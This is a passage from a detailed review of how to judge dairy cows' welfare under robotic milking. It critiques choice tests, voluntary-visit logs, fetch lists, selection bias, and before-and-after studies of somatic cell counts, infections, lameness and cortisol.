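Only the high yielders' rise from 1.2 to 4.0 milkings was statistically significant. Prescott and colleagues concluded that some cows find milking rewarding and others unpleasant, but that the motivation to be milked is weak overall. They thought feed was probably necessary to bring cows to a robot. This supports Millar's doubts about calling such visits voluntary, at least if "voluntary" means that the cow came for the milking.

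The maze results are less clear than the robot results. The high yielders' average of 3.3 out of 5 choices a day comes to about 10 out of 15 over three days, short of the 12 that a single cow would need in the example above. Some high yielders were much more decided, with at least one never choosing milking and at least one always choosing it.

A high yielder makes about 5 litres of milk in 3.5 hours and a low yielder about 2 litres, so a cow that had just been milked had little reason to go again. A cow that turns down some of five daily milkings may still want two or three. The high yielders were milked 3.3 times a day, more than the two milkings that most parlours provide.

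The third experiment shows only that those cows preferred that portion of feed to milking. To measure how strong the preference is, researchers could adapt the method Dawkins used with the hens and vary the hours since the last milking, or shrink the portion until some cows chose milking.

Groups of six leave a lot of room for error when individual cows differ this much. In the maze, high yielders chose 1.2 more milkings a day than low yielders, which would matter on a farm, but with so few cows the difference could have been chance. The low yielders' visits to the robot doubled when feed arrived, and this too could have been chance. They received only 2 kilograms of feed a day, compared with 4 for the high yielders, so their weaker response may reflect the smaller reward.

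The robot was also an early one, and a cow that stayed away may have disliked the clumsy machine more than the milking. Cows that never entered the robot must also have had their milk removed some other way, which would have weakened their motive to visit. The experiments are good evidence that feed attracted cows to that robot, but they can't show how today's cows would respond to a current machine without feed.

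### Shouting, calves and pasture

Choice and motivation tests can also address questions on which people have strong but unreliable intuitions. Pajor, Rushen and de Passillé (2003), in *Dairy cattle's choice of handling treatments in a Y-maze*, tested how cattle like to be handled. They balanced the maze arm, the handler and the colour of the handler's clothes across treatments. They first confirmed that the method worked by testing 34 heifers, which chose a pail of feed over no treatment, and no treatment over hitting and shouting.

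Adult cows showed no significant preference between a shout and a blow, or between a shout and an electric prod. They avoided shouting when the alternative was silence or a gentle voice, but they did not choose the gentle voice over silence. A farmer may therefore help the cows more by not shouting than by talking kindly to them. Each test used 24 cows, so the results do not prove that a shout is as bad as a prod.

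In *Effect of cow-calf contact on cow motivation to reunite with their calf*, Wenker, Bokkers and colleagues (2020) measured how much weight a cow would push to reach her own calf. Before calving, they trained the cows to open a gate for feed. After calving, they put fresh feed on the cow's side of the gate so that she would not push out of hunger. They raised the weight daily, up to 90 kilograms, and stopped when a cow failed on three days in a row.

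Cows that spent nights with their calves and suckled them pushed 45.8 kilograms on average. Those that spent nights with their calves but wore a net over the udder pushed 24.3, and cows separated within two hours of birth pushed 21.6. The researchers had expected little or no effort from the separated cows, but most opened the gate.

*Dairy cows' motivation to nurse their calves* (Jensen, Bateson and colleagues, 2024) tested cows eight to nine weeks after calving. Cows that had recently lost much of their daily time with their calves worked much harder to reach them than cows that still had them for 23 hours a day. This doesn't show that the second group cared less about their calves, because they had been apart for only an hour, whereas the first group had been unable to nurse for at least 11. The effort an animal makes to reach something measures how much more of it the animal wants at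 that moment, and this also applies to a cow milked 3.5 hours ago.

The training requirement also affects the result. Only 13 of the 26 cows that had lived without their calves since shortly after birth learned to use the gate, compared with 54 of the other 55. Leaving out the cows that did not learn may have removed the least motivated ones and raised that group's average. Fourteen cows opened the heaviest gate, so their limit remains unknown.

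Pasture is more relevant to the robot, since farms that install one often keep their cows indoors. In *Dairy cows value access to pasture as highly as fresh feed* (2017), von Keyserlingk, Cestari and colleagues had 22 cows push a weighted gate to reach fresh feed and later pasture, adding 7 kilograms to the gate each day. On average the cows pushed up to 36.9 kilograms for feed and 31.2 for pasture, a difference that was not statistically significant. Fresh feed was freely available in the barn during the pasture test, so hunger does not explain the pushing. The cows also worked harder for pasture after the evening milking than after the morning milking.

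The title slightly overstates the result. The figures are compatible with a real gap of up to about 13 kilograms in favour of feed, and all the cows had the feed test first. But even if the gap is that large, the cows put considerable effort into going outside, which suggests that an indoor cow with a full trough still lacks something she wants.

### Objections to inferring interests from choices

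An animal can choose only among the options researchers offer. Franks (2019), in *What do animals want?*, points out that anything left out of an experiment effectively gets a value of zero until someone thinks to include it. The cows in Prescott's maze, for instance, could choose between the milking machine and no milking, but had no option to nurse a calf.

Adding an option can even reverse the order of the others. *Mechanisms of decision-making and the interpretation of choice tests* (Bateson, 2004) shows how with a numerical example, applied here to stalls. Suppose stall A scores 40 for comfort and 20 for feed, and stall B scores 20 for comfort and 40 for feed. They tie whether the cow adds up the scores or ranks the stalls on each feature and adds up the ranks.

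If stall C is added, with 30 for comfort and 10 for feed, the totals for A and B stay the same, but B drops from second to third on comfort. A cow that goes by ranks now prefers A. Bateson lists seven experiments in which an extra option shifted the preferences of honeybees, starlings, jays or hummingbirds. The previous section's formula for inferring wants from choices rules out such shifts, because it keeps the odds of choosing one option over another the same whatever else is available.

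Researchers can respond by adding options and checking whether the order of preference holds. Fraser and Matthews suggest looking to the species' natural history for ideas about what to offer. A narrow test can still help a farmer choose between two stall designs, provided nobody takes it as proof that the preferred stall is good.

Choices can also be short-sighted. Fraser and Matthews give Duncan's example of hens that lay in trap-nests, which shut behind them and may hold them for hours without food or water. The hens keep using the nests, but this does not show that they accept being trapped, because they may be responding only to the urge to lay. A cow that wants to eat too much concentrate is a similar case.

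Some short-sighted choices come from missing information, which training can supply. *Food preferences in farm animals* describes birds that ate at random from two feeds that looked alike. After six days of learning to link each feed's colour with its effects, the birds picked the one that suited the temperature of their room. Training cannot cover delayed harms such as infection, so an evaluator also needs health records. In *The science of animal suffering*, Dawkins asks both whether a change will improve an animal's health and whether it will give the animal what it wants.

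Past experience also shapes choices. Hens from battery cages at first tended to choose a cage over the outdoor run, but this preference weakened after a few minutes' experience of the run. Sows initially favoured the concrete floors they knew, but this preference weakened after several weeks' experience of the alternative. Cows that have known only a parlour might avoid a robot for the same reason. Researchers should therefore let animals live with each option before testing them, and test animals with different histories. Dawkins's hens came to prefer the run whether they had lived in cages or outside, which is much stronger evidence than a preference found in only one group.

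Franks raises a harder version of this objection. In earlier experiments rats worked hard for opioids, but they avoided the drugs when they lived with other rats in a complex environment, so there may be no neutral setting in which to measure what a rat wants. Breeding also changes what animals want. Gene editing might one day produce a pig that wants to live in a narrow stall, and choice tests alone could not show that such a pig was well off.

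Finally, an animal may prefer the better of two bad options. A neutral alternative can reveal this, as it did when Pajor's cows chose silence over shouting. Researchers can also measure avoidance. Rushen found that sheep immobilised with an electric current at the end of a runway became harder to move along it than sheep restrained without the current, although some vets had claimed that the current made restraint less distressing.

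Bodily measures provide another check, and they do not always agree with how hard an animal works to get something. Franks cites a study in which sows showed no motivation to reach rubber mats, although earlier work had found that the mats made sows more comfortable. Low effort is therefore weak evidence that something does not matter to an animal.

Motivation tests are especially poor at measuring the value of choice itself, which makers of milking robots advertise. Franks argues that these tests will tend to undervalue the step from no choice to some, because an animal being tested already decides whether to work. The tests also assume that animals would rather avoid effort, but animals of many species sometimes work for food they could get without working. Cattle do this too, according to *Domestic cattle (Bos taurus taurus) are motivated to obtain forage*.

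Franks suggests a conditioned place preference test instead. An animal learns to associate a place with an experience, and researchers later record how long it stays there without the experience. To test the milking robot, researchers could let cows choose their milking times in one pen and milk them on a fixed schedule in another, with the same feed, machine and number of milkings in both. If the cows later spent more time in the first pen when no milking was available, that would be evidence that they value choosing the time. Prescott's experiments measured only whether cows wanted to be milked.

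## What voluntary visits to the robot show

A milking robot records every visit, so a farm that owns one collects data on its cows' behaviour without running an experiment. *Temporal Distribution of Milking Events in a Dairy Herd* (Szambelan, Busanello and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 94,000 milkings of 130 cows from one year on a Brazilian farm, whereas Prescott's experiments used groups of six. The robot also records cows that would never have learned to use a maze, and it does so in the barn where they live.

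A log of voluntary visits records what a cow chose but not what she turned down, which the researcher would know in a choice test. If she enters the robot unprompted at five in the morning, we can't tell whether the feed trough was empty, the beds were full, or the cow that usually blocks the gate had just lain down. Most successful visits also include both feed and milking, so it is hard to separate her interest in one from her interest in the other. At best, a visit is evidence that the robot and everything that came with it were better than whatever else she could do at that moment.

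### Feed and gates

Prescott found that feed drew cows to an early milking robot more reliably than milking did, and farms still depend on feed to attract them. Herds milked by robots commonly eat a mixed ration at a trough and get concentrate in the robot. In *Encouraging Voluntary Visits in Automatic Milking Systems*, Goldsmith describes a trial in which researchers moved pellets from the trough to the robot while keeping the overall diet similar. The cows then came to the robot more often, although the milking had not changed.

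Larger portions of concentrate do not always bring more visits. In the pasture herd studied in *Effect of Minimum Milking Interval on Traffic and Milk Production of Cows*, cows given more concentrate averaged 2.22 milkings a day, compared with 2.17 for cows given less. This compares two amounts of feed, so it doesn't show how many cows would have come without any.

The layout of the barn matters too. With free traffic, cows walk between the beds, the feed and the robot as they like. With forced traffic, one-way gates make the robot the only route from the beds to the feed. Guided traffic is a milder version, in which a sorting gate sends cows that are due for milking to the robot and lets the others through to the feed. The review *Unlocking insights* concludes that forced traffic may increase visits but alters the cows' behaviour, and that farmers with free traffic often still have to fetch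 some cows.

*Forced traffic in automatic milking systems effectively reduces the need to get cows* (Bach, Devant and colleagues, 2009) compared free and forced traffic in a herd of 85 cows over three-month periods. Forced traffic reduced the need for fetching and changed how the cows ate, but it did not raise their milk yield. An evaluator who judged the two layouts by how many cows came unaided would pick forced traffic, which gave the cows less choice.

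Ketelaar-de Lauwere, Ipema and colleagues, in *The influence of the accessibility of concentrate on the behaviour of cows*, tested a compromise with 20 cows. The cows could always reach their beds and forage. For the first three weeks, they could reach the main concentrate feeder only by going through the robot, and they left the feeder through a one-way gate. For the next three weeks, the researchers removed the gate so the cows could walk straight to the feeder.

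The cows averaged 7.5 visits to the robot and 3.0 milkings a day with the gate in place, compared with 6.5 visits and 2.6 milkings without it. All the cows had the treatments in the same order, so growing experience or the stage of lactation may explain part of the difference. The gate did not measurably reduce the time the cows spent lying down, and there was less waiting and aggression at the feeder with the gate in place.

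In a second experiment with 20 other cows, the cows always had to go through the robot to reach the feeder, and the researchers changed how often a new portion became available. Whether it came every two hours or every four, the cows made about seven visits and had nearly three milkings a day. But with the four-hour portions they ate more concentrate and lay down for 662 minutes a day instead of 602, a difference that counting visits to the robot would not have shown.

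### Cows that come early and cows that queue

Turning cows away before their minimum milking interval is up can raise the number of visits. In the pasture herd, some cows had a minimum interval of four hours and others six. Cows on the four-hour rule averaged 2.26 milkings and 0.93 refusals a day, or about 3.2 visits. Cows on the six-hour rule averaged 2.13 milkings and 1.23 refusals, or about 3.4 visits. The six-hour rule produced more visits only because cows that left unmilked had to come back, so the higher count doesn't show that cows preferred it.

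A count of milkings also leaves out the time cows spend waiting for the robot. *Milking time behavior of dairy cows in a free-flow automated milking system* (Solano, Halbach and colleagues, 2022) reports that cows in a free-traffic barn waited an average of 1.5 hours a day. Individual cows waited from 5 minutes to 5 hours, and those that waited longer spent less time lying down.

A long wait could mean that a cow badly wants to use the robot, just as pushing a weighted gate could show how much she wants what is behind it. It could also mean that stronger cows keep getting in ahead of her. Some cows have no choice about waiting because workers put them in a fetch pen beside the robot, a practice that Solano and colleagues list among the reasons that waiting times differed.

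The time of a visit is just as hard to interpret. Bach and Cabrera (2018) point out in *Adapting Current Practices for Automatic Milking Systems* that cattle tend to feed together, around dawn and dusk, but a robot milks one cow at a time. On the Brazilian farm, most milkings fell between 4 and 11 in the morning or between 2 and 6 in the afternoon. A timid cow that comes at two in the morning may like the quiet, or she may have failed to get in at dusk.

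### Fetch cows

Farms decide when a cow is overdue by the hours since her last milking, the milk she should have made by then, or both. In the experiments by Ketelaar-de Lauwere and colleagues, workers checked twice a day and fetched any cow that had gone 18 hours or longer without being milked. A British farmer told Holloway and Bear that when he sees on the computer's list that a cow has not come for 18 hours, he goes straight to her to find out what is wrong.

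Goldsmith reports surveys in which farms fetched between 4% and 25% of the herd. Some of that range may come from differences in how long farms let a cow go between visits before listing her for fetching. If a cow usually comes every 13 hours, a farm with a 12-hour limit will list her as a fetch cow, while a farm with a 14-hour limit will count her as a voluntary visitor. An evaluator comparing farms therefore has to apply the same limit to all of them.

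The daily figure also makes the problem seem confined to a few difficult cows. On a Tennessee farm that Goldsmith describes, only 5% of the herd was on the list on any one day, but 80% of the cows appeared on it at least once over seven months. Some were probably newly calved cows still learning the routine, which takes most cows four to seven days, according to a survey of farmers.

A cow may stay away because she is in pain. Goldsmith cites research in which lame cows were 2.2 times as likely as others to need fetching, and other research in which cows with mastitis changed how often they came for milking up to a week before diagnosis. A cow may also be afraid of the machine or of the cows standing around it. Younger and less bold cows hesitate more, particularly in free-traffic barns, where competition at the entrance can be fiercer. Crowding also makes fetching more common, with cows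 1.6 times as likely to need it for each 13-percentage-point rise in the ratio of cows to beds.

She may also not want the feed, either because she is sick and has lost her appetite or because she has filled up at the trough. Cows visited the robot slightly less often on farms where the trough ration contained more readily available energy. Finally, she may dislike being milked by the robot. This is the reason an evaluator would most like to know about, but it is the hardest to identify from the list.

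These explanations call for different responses. A lame cow needs treatment, while a timid one may do better in a separate group. Bach and Cabrera suggest separating cows in their first lactation from older ones where possible. They also say the usual recommendation is free traffic, with farms paying people to fetch cows when the waiting area is less crowded. Free traffic makes the fetch list longer but gives the other cows more freedom, so a farm with a long list is not necessarily worse for its cows.

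Fetching cows can also inflate the count of voluntary visits. A fetched cow's milking may be mistaken for a voluntary one unless workers record which cows they brought. A person walking through the barn may also prompt other cows to get up and go to the robot.

### Choosing among 22 robots

Logs are better evidence when the cow has several similar options and we know what they were. In the master's thesis *Effects of Pre-Milking Waiting Time and Selection Behavior in Cows* (Colorado State University), Weng Zheng (2025) used 1,762,461 milkings of 3,705 cows to look for consistent choices among robots. The herd belonged to an organic farm in Texas that used batch milking. Workers brought the cows in groups to a building with two rows of 11 robots, starting at 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. Most cows could then choose which robot to enter and when, though workers steered the last of the newly calved cows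 towards the machines. Every robot offered alfalfa pellets.

Weng Zheng scored each cow's consistency over 30-day periods. If f is the share of her milkings that took place at her most-used robot, and there are n robots, the score is

(f − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n).

The measure is 0 for a cow that uses all 22 robots equally and 1 for a cow that always uses the same one. The average was close to 0.2, or about 14 of 60 milkings at a cow's favourite robot.

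A cow with no preference would still score slightly above 0, because one robot would get more visits by chance. If she picked at random 60 times, her most-used robot would get about six milkings, for a score of about 0.06. The observed average is well above that, and Weng Zheng's statistical tests also rejected random choice. Løvendahl, Sørensen and colleagues also found consistent choices among 1,231 cows in herds where groups shared two robots (*Genetic variation in choice consistency for cows accessing automatic milking units*). According to Weng Zheng, later Danish work found that cows stuck to their usual robot even when they had to wait for it. This is stronger evidence of a preference, because the cows gave up time to use that robot.

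Some of the consistency may reflect habit or rank instead. Holsteins, the largest cows in the Texas herd, had the highest scores, and Jerseys had the lowest. Holsteins also waited an average of 26 minutes for milking, compared with 42 for Jerseys. The student's supervisor, Pablo Pinedo, said the Holsteins tended to dominate the available stations. He was speaking to DeLaval, which made the robots and funded the research. A Jersey that spread her visits across many robots may have had a favourite but rarely got to use it.

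The study is good evidence that many cows distinguish between robots. This has practical uses, such as prompting someone to check a machine for a fault if nearly every cow avoids it. But the study cannot show that cows like robotic milking, because workers brought them to be milked and they could choose only among 22 robots, with no option to use a parlour or skip milking. The student told DeLaval that cows have clear preferences about milking and should have as many options as possible. The first claim holds for the choice of robot, but the second needs a different study, because every cow had the same 22 robots and nobody tested whether having fewer would have bothered her.

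### The cows that are no longer in the log

A log from an established robot herd covers only the cows that remain. Holloway and Bear describe how farmers choose, and increasingly breed, cows whose udders and teats the robot can handle, and may remove cows that do not suit it. In 2010 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported on a vet who operated on cows' udders to lift them within reach of the robot's arm. The operation was illegal, but it saved the cows from slaughter.

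Researchers have also begun to score cows on how well they adapt to milking robots. *Modeling the Adaptation of Dairy Cows to Automatic Milking Systems* develops a "Robotic Adaptability Index" from 40,233 milkings of 796 first-lactation cows on seven Polish farms. A farmer could use such a score to decide which cows to give more training and which to cull. Anyone evaluating the robot should also treat a low score as evidence about the robot itself.

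When a farmer removes the cows that cope worst, the fetch list gets shorter and the herd's average welfare score rises, but no cow is better off.

Sometimes the farmer gets rid of the robot instead. The Dutch dairy magazine *Veeteelt* described a case in 2004 in which up to 20% of a herd refused to use the robot, and the farmer went back to a conventional parlour. This is one farm with early equipment, so it is weak evidence of how often cows refuse. But it shows a second kind of selection. Farms where the robot fails stop producing robot logs, so a dataset drawn from current users will leave them out.

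Companies that judge software by engagement, such as daily visits or time spent, face similar problems. Notifications and rewards for daily use bring people back, much as concentrate brings cows to the robot. Someone who asks a chatbot the same question three times because the first two answers were poor counts as three uses, like a cow that returns because the robot turned her away. People who dislike the product leave, and the average then covers only those who stayed. Companies can at least ask the people who left why they did.

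### More informative ways to use a log

The most useful change would be to reduce the robot's feed to nothing in steps, moving it to the trough so that no cow is underfed. Workers would still fetch any cow that had gone longer than a fixed time without milking. If most cows still came on their own, that would be good evidence that something about the milking attracted them. If visits collapsed, the visits logged earlier were mainly for the feed.

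Researchers could then check whether cows became more likely to visit as the hours since their last milking increased. If the robot gave no feed, this pattern would suggest that cows came to relieve a full udder. If it did give feed, the pattern would be ambiguous, because cows that get nothing when they come too early may learn to wait until they can get feed.

Each cow also needs her own record of how often people fetched her, how often the robot turned her away, and how long she waited. Measuring the wait usually requires combining the robot's log with data from another sensor. Weng Zheng, for example, used pedometers that recorded when each cow entered the building. A cow that suddenly visits less often needs a health check, whereas one that has needed fetching since her first week may be afraid, rank low in the herd, or dislike the machine.

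Kicking during milking is also informative, because the feed that draws a cow into the robot doesn't explain it. In the Texas herd, cows in their first lactation kicked off the teat cups in 6 to 7% of milkings, compared with about 4 to 5% for older cows. DeLaval reports that such problems became less frequent among new cows within a few months and eventually fell to the level of older cows. The new cows may have got used to the robot, but the average would also fall if the worst kickers left the herd.

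To tell these apart, the analysis has to include every cow present when the robot arrived and every heifer due to join the herd afterwards. This includes cows that the farmer rejected because of their udders before they entered the robot, and cows that left later, with the date and reason recorded.

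## Measuring health and stress before and after the robot

A cow can walk into a milking robot unprompted and still have a sore foot or an infected udder, so an evaluator has to examine her body as well. Researchers have done this on many farms that switched from parlours to robots. But few studies cover the long-term effects on welfare, according to *Unlocking insights*, which mapped 427 papers on robots and the health, welfare and behaviour of cows.

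### Outcomes that matter to the cow

A useful outcome matters to the cow and can be recorded the same way whichever machine milks her. In *Welfare of dairy cows*, an opinion for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues (2023) recommend measures taken from the animal herself. For lameness, assessors score how each cow walks and look for lesions on her feet. For mastitis, farms count new clinical cases, in which the cow shows signs of illness, and track each cow's somatic cell count.

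Lameness and clinical mastitis are often painful, so more of either is bad for cows. A high cell count is harder to interpret. It can come from subclinical mastitis, an inflammation without visible signs, and Nielsen and colleagues regard its effect on welfare as unknown.

The number of recorded clinical mastitis cases can change on the day a farm switches to robots even if the cows' udder health does not, because parlour workers spot mastitis by eye and robots detect it with sensors. To avoid this, the same person should examine the cows by the same method before and after the switch.

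Lying time matters because cows need long periods of rest. Gaworski (2023), in *Behavior of Cows in the Lying Area*, filmed 48 cows over 26 days to see how many were lying down when workers came to take them to the parlour. Each cow's score is the share of milkings for which she had to get up, so a cow found lying down at 13 of the 52 milkings scores 0.25. Gaworski counts such interruptions as an argument for robots, but the study included no herd milked by robots. Cows in those herds can also lose rest when they queue for the robot or are fetched to it. Total lying time over 24 hours would capture all of these losses.

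Deaths are an obvious outcome to record, but culling is ambiguous. A farm may cull fewer cows because they are healthier or because it keeps lame ones longer. In *Performance perception of Canadian dairy producers*, a survey of 97 herds that adopted robots, the average culling rate rose by 1.3%. Farmers might have culled cows that could not use the robot or replaced low-yielding cows faster, so the rate is hard to interpret without the reasons for culling.

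Farms record milk yield more carefully than any other outcome, but it is a poor measure of welfare. Farmers can raise it by milking more often, feeding more concentrate or breeding for it, none of which necessarily improves a cow's life. Nielsen and colleagues could not derive any useful links from the literature between welfare and the data farms already hold, such as yield and herd size. A sudden drop in one cow's yield is still a good reason to check her for illness.

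*Minimally Invasive Markers of Stress and Production Parameters in Dairy Cows* (Jerram, Van Winden and Fowkes, 2020) gives an example of milk yield rising while welfare remained poor. After an English farm installed robots, average yield rose from 33 to 36.5 kilograms a day, but nearly half of the herd was still lame.

### Comparing farms, cows and years

Comparing robot farms with parlour farms at a single point in time is the quickest way to study the robot, but farms that can afford robots may also have better barns or more skilled managers.

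Following the same cows before and after the switch removes many of these differences, because each cow keeps her genes and much of her history. But she gets older, and the weather, feed and staff may change at the same time. UW–Madison Extension's *Case study of a mastitis investigation in an automatic milking system* describes a farm that built a new barn with sand beds when it installed two robots. Nielsen and colleagues report that cows on sand have lower cell counts than cows on organic bedding, so a before-and-after comparison there would have mixed the effect of the sand with the effect of the robots.

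Adding control farms, which keep their parlours over the same period, helps with changes that affect everyone. Suppose researchers record the share of cows with a cell count above 200,000 on two groups of farms:

| Invented example | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farms that installed robots | 20% | 26% | +6 points |
| Farms that kept their parlours | 19% | 24% | +5 points |

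Counts rose by six percentage points on farms that installed a robot, but they also rose by five points on farms that installed nothing, perhaps because of a hot summer. Subtracting the second rise from the first leaves one point to attribute to the robot. Without the second row, the robot would appear to have caused the whole rise. The subtraction assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without robots, which researchers can check by seeing whether the two groups' figures moved together in earlier years.

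Real trends can be large enough to distort a before-and-after comparison. Fabri, Scherpenzeel and colleagues (2026) found in *Explaining trends in bulk milk somatic cell count from dairy herds* that cell counts in Dutch bulk milk, the pooled milk in a farm's tank, fell steadily from 2002 to 2018 and then rose. A farm that installed robots in 2010 would probably have seen its counts fall even without them.

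The Dutch counts rose steeply in 2022. Fabri and colleagues attribute this partly to a doubling of the milk price and partly to the national milk laboratory recalibrating its test on 1 January that year. A farmer who installed a robot in December 2021 could have seen a higher count in January without any change in the cows' udders. Fabri and colleagues also link the longer rise since 2018 to older cows, larger herds and the growing share of herds with robots. A national average is a poor control because it includes the robot farms.

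Some researchers have used better controls. De Koning, Slaghuis and van der Vorst, in *Robotic milking and milk quality*, compared Dutch, German and Danish farms that introduced robots with conventional farms, and found a small but significant increase in cell counts after the robots arrived. Hamann and Reinecke started 80 cows in a conventional system and moved half to a robot after two months. Udder health improved slightly in the robot group compared with the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

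The weaker design is still common, partly because it is cheap. Liao, Wang and colleagues, for example, studied a single Taiwanese herd before and after two robots arrived in 2020 (*Impact of Automated Milking Systems on Productivity, Milk Composition, and Udder Health*).

### Cell counts after the switch

Crocco, Magro and colleagues (2025) ran one of the largest before-and-after studies, *Milk yield and quality of dairy cows transitioning from milking parlour*. They used milk records from 2012 to 2024 and included only cows that had been milked both in a parlour and by a robot. The main dataset has 38,290 records from 1,463 Holsteins in 31 herds, about 26 per cow. A smaller one has 8,892 records from 403 Holstein, Brown Swiss and Simmental cows in 11 mixed herds.

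In the 31 Holstein herds, cows gave 1.40 kilograms more milk a day with the robot than in the parlour, after adjustment for stage of lactation and number of calvings. The gain was largest for cows in their first lactation. Cell counts were also higher, as were the odds of a count above 200,000. The milk had more urea, a higher pH, and a lower casein index (the share of protein that is casein, which matters for cheese).

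In the mixed herds, the difference in yield was not significant, but the casein index again fell across breeds. Brown Swiss and Simmental cows showed no significant difference in the odds of a high cell count. Those breeds may cope better, but an effect would also have been harder to detect with so few cows.

The study includes only cows with records from both systems, so it leaves out cows that the farmer culled before or soon after the robot arrived, and heifers that joined later and were never milked in the parlour. The robot records from first lactations all come from within months of the switch, because those cows must have started that lactation in the parlour.

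Crocco and colleagues conclude that the decline in milk quality suggests the transition stressed the cows. This is possible, but they analysed milk data and had no direct measure of stress such as cortisol, heart rate or behaviour. If the upheaval of the switch caused the higher counts, the counts should have risen at the switch and fallen as the cows settled in. The model they describe cannot test this because it compares parlour records with robot records and has no term for the time since the switch.

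Other studies do suggest a temporary rise. The review *Milk somatic cells, factors influencing their release, future prospects, and practical utility* cites work that followed bulk milk from two years before installation to four years after. Somatic cell counts were higher in the first year with the robot, but after three years they were lower than before installation. Van Drie (2021), in the dairy magazine *Veeteelt*, describes an analysis by the researcher Van den Borne and the student Niek van Grinsven of herds that switched to robotic milking between 2007 and 2019. Udder health got worse around the switch, but less so in 2019 than in 2007.

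A temporary rise could come from the farmer's inexperience rather than from stress in the cows. In the first year, the farmer is still learning which alarms to act on and how to keep the machine clean. The smaller effect in 2019 could also reflect better robots and more experienced advisers.

There are several other explanations for the changes in the milk:

- Robot cows are milked at irregular intervals. Mollenhorst, Hidayat and colleagues, in *The relationship between milking interval and somatic cell count*, found higher counts in cows whose intervals varied more, although the association was limited.
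- More frequent milking may raise the count. *Effects of Housing and Management Factors on Selected Indicators* links milking more than twice a day with higher counts.
- One robot milks dozens of cows with the same set of cups, so bacteria can spread between them if it does not rinse or steam the cups properly.
- Robot milk may differ even when cows are used to the machine. De Marchi and Pozza (2024), in *Milking system and diet forage type effect on milk quality*, found a higher pH in robot milk than in conventional milk, so a higher pH is not a specific sign of a stressful transition.
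- Farms often change the ration when they install robots, and the amount of urea in milk depends heavily on diet.

The study also had no control herds, so a general rise in cell counts over the period could explain part of the difference. It is good evidence that these Holsteins had more high counts after the switch, weaker evidence that the robot caused the increase, and even weaker evidence that the cows were stressed.

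### Cell counts and new infections can diverge

A cell count measures the udder's reaction, while a bacterial culture tests for the infection itself. In *Milking System Changeover and Effects Thereof on the Occurrence of Intramammary Infections*, Katthöfer and colleagues (2025) used both on 138 Holsteins at a German farm that replaced its parlour with four robots in May 2023. Over five weeks, vets took milk from each quarter of the udder three times before the switch and three times after. They counted a new infection when a sample contained a bacterium that was absent from the same quarter's previous sample.

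The average cell count per quarter rose from 11,940 two days before the switch to 60,117 eight days after it, about five times as high. This increase alone does not show that the robot harmed the cows' udders.

But the rate of new infections did not differ significantly between the two periods (p = 0.988). Katthöfer and colleagues think the cell count rose because of when they took the samples. Before the switch, they sampled cows just before a scheduled milking. Afterwards, they herded the cows back into the old parlour regardless of when the robot had last milked them. Samples taken soon after milking tend to have higher counts, even without more inflammation.

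They support this explanation by saying that the count in the farm's bulk milk did not rise. But all seven bulk readings they list, which range from 95,000 to 165,000, date from after the switch. The nearest earlier figure is an average of 166,000 across individual cows, which is not quite the same measure. The timing explanation is still plausible, but the bulk readings support it less strongly than a before-and-after series would.

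The infection result also has limits. New infections appeared in 11.0% of samples at the first visit after the switch and 27.4% a week later, so the variation could hide a moderate effect of the robot. Many samples were contaminated, including 120 of the 552 from the first visit. Most of the bacteria were minor species that also live on skin or in bedding, so some apparent infections may have been contamination too. The trial found no sign of a surge in infections on one farm during the first three weeks, which is weaker than Katthöfer and colleagues' claim that it "confirmed" the switch had no negative influence on udder health.

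Across the same visits, the share of teat ends free of rough, thickened skin fell from 80% to 67% in a single week, although such changes normally take two to eight weeks. Katthöfer and colleagues attributed the drop to inconsistency among the three to five vets who did the scoring.

### Lameness

Jerram and colleagues avoided that problem by having one researcher score the whole herd. The farm, in West Sussex, milked about 100 cows and replaced its parlour with two Lely robots in February 2018. The researcher scored the cows' gait about every two months from late 2016 to the end of 2018, on a scale from 0 (sound) to 3 (severely lame).

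The share of cows scoring 2 or 3 was 46% before the robots and 49% afterwards, a difference well within chance. The national figure was about 28%. Over the same period, average cell counts fell from 223,000 to 157,000 and the cows stayed in good body condition, so the robots would have looked like a clear success in a report that covered only milk and udders.

The researchers had expected lameness to fall because cows no longer had to stand in a yard before milking or turn sharp corners in the parlour. It did not fall, and one likely reason is that regular footbaths stopped. Cows leaving the old parlour had walked through disinfectant five times a week, which helps control an infectious foot disease, but there was not enough room for a bath at the exit of one of the robots. Cows were also lamest in summer, when they walked further to pasture. Jerram and colleagues add that the farmer may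 have kept some cows with bad feet because they coped well with the robot.

The robot's position in the barn made the footbath harder to use, although the footbath was not part of the robot. A farmer deciding whether to buy a robot should count the loss of the footbath as an effect of the robot, while an engineer comparing milking machines would want to separate it out.

*Impact of Automation Level of Dairy Farms in Northern and Central Germany* (Lavrijsen-Kromwijk, Demba and colleagues, 2024) found far less lameness. One trained assessor visited 32 farms that all kept Holsteins indoors in barns with individual beds. Across robot and parlour farms together, an average of 6.7% of cows were moderately lame and 0.6% severely lame, though on one farm 38% were moderately lame.

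The assessor used the Welfare Quality protocol, a European scheme that combines 27 measures into scores from 0 to 100. Farms with robots averaged 41.4 for good health, and farms with conventional milking averaged 40.8. On robot farms, 14.4% of cows had high cell counts, defined as 400,000 or more, compared with 13.2% on conventional farms. Neither difference was significant.

The study did find an advantage for automation more broadly. Lavrijsen-Kromwijk and colleagues gave each farm points for automating milking, feeding, dung removal and bedding. The 12 most automated farms had no severely lame cows. The researchers think the likely reason is automatic bedding, which kept the beds clean, dry and soft. Only farms in this group had it. These farms also removed dung at least once an hour. It would be a mistake to credit the milking robot with the lack of severe lameness.

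The milking system cannot explain the gap between 49% lameness in West Sussex and about 7% in Germany, because the English farm had nearly as much lameness with its parlour. Differences in floors, beds, foot care and scoring scales could all contribute. To compare lameness on robot and parlour farms, an evaluator needs trained people to score both groups on the same scale, because farmers' own estimates may be too low.

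### Cortisol, heart rate and kicking

Cows release the hormone cortisol under stress, among other conditions. Its level rises in blood about ten minutes after a stressful event and in saliva after about twenty. Cortisol in dung reflects roughly the previous day, while cortisol in a few centimetres of hair reflects several months. A saliva test could therefore detect stress from a frightening milking but would miss months of low-level strain unless researchers repeated it many times.

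Hair cortisol does not reliably detect sick cows either. Jerram and colleagues cite a threshold of 4.17 picograms per milligram for separating sick cows from healthy ones. This threshold detects 62.4% of sick cows (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 69.3% of healthy ones (its specificity). Long-term lameness does not seem to raise hair cortisol, so a normal reading does not show that a cow is free of pain.

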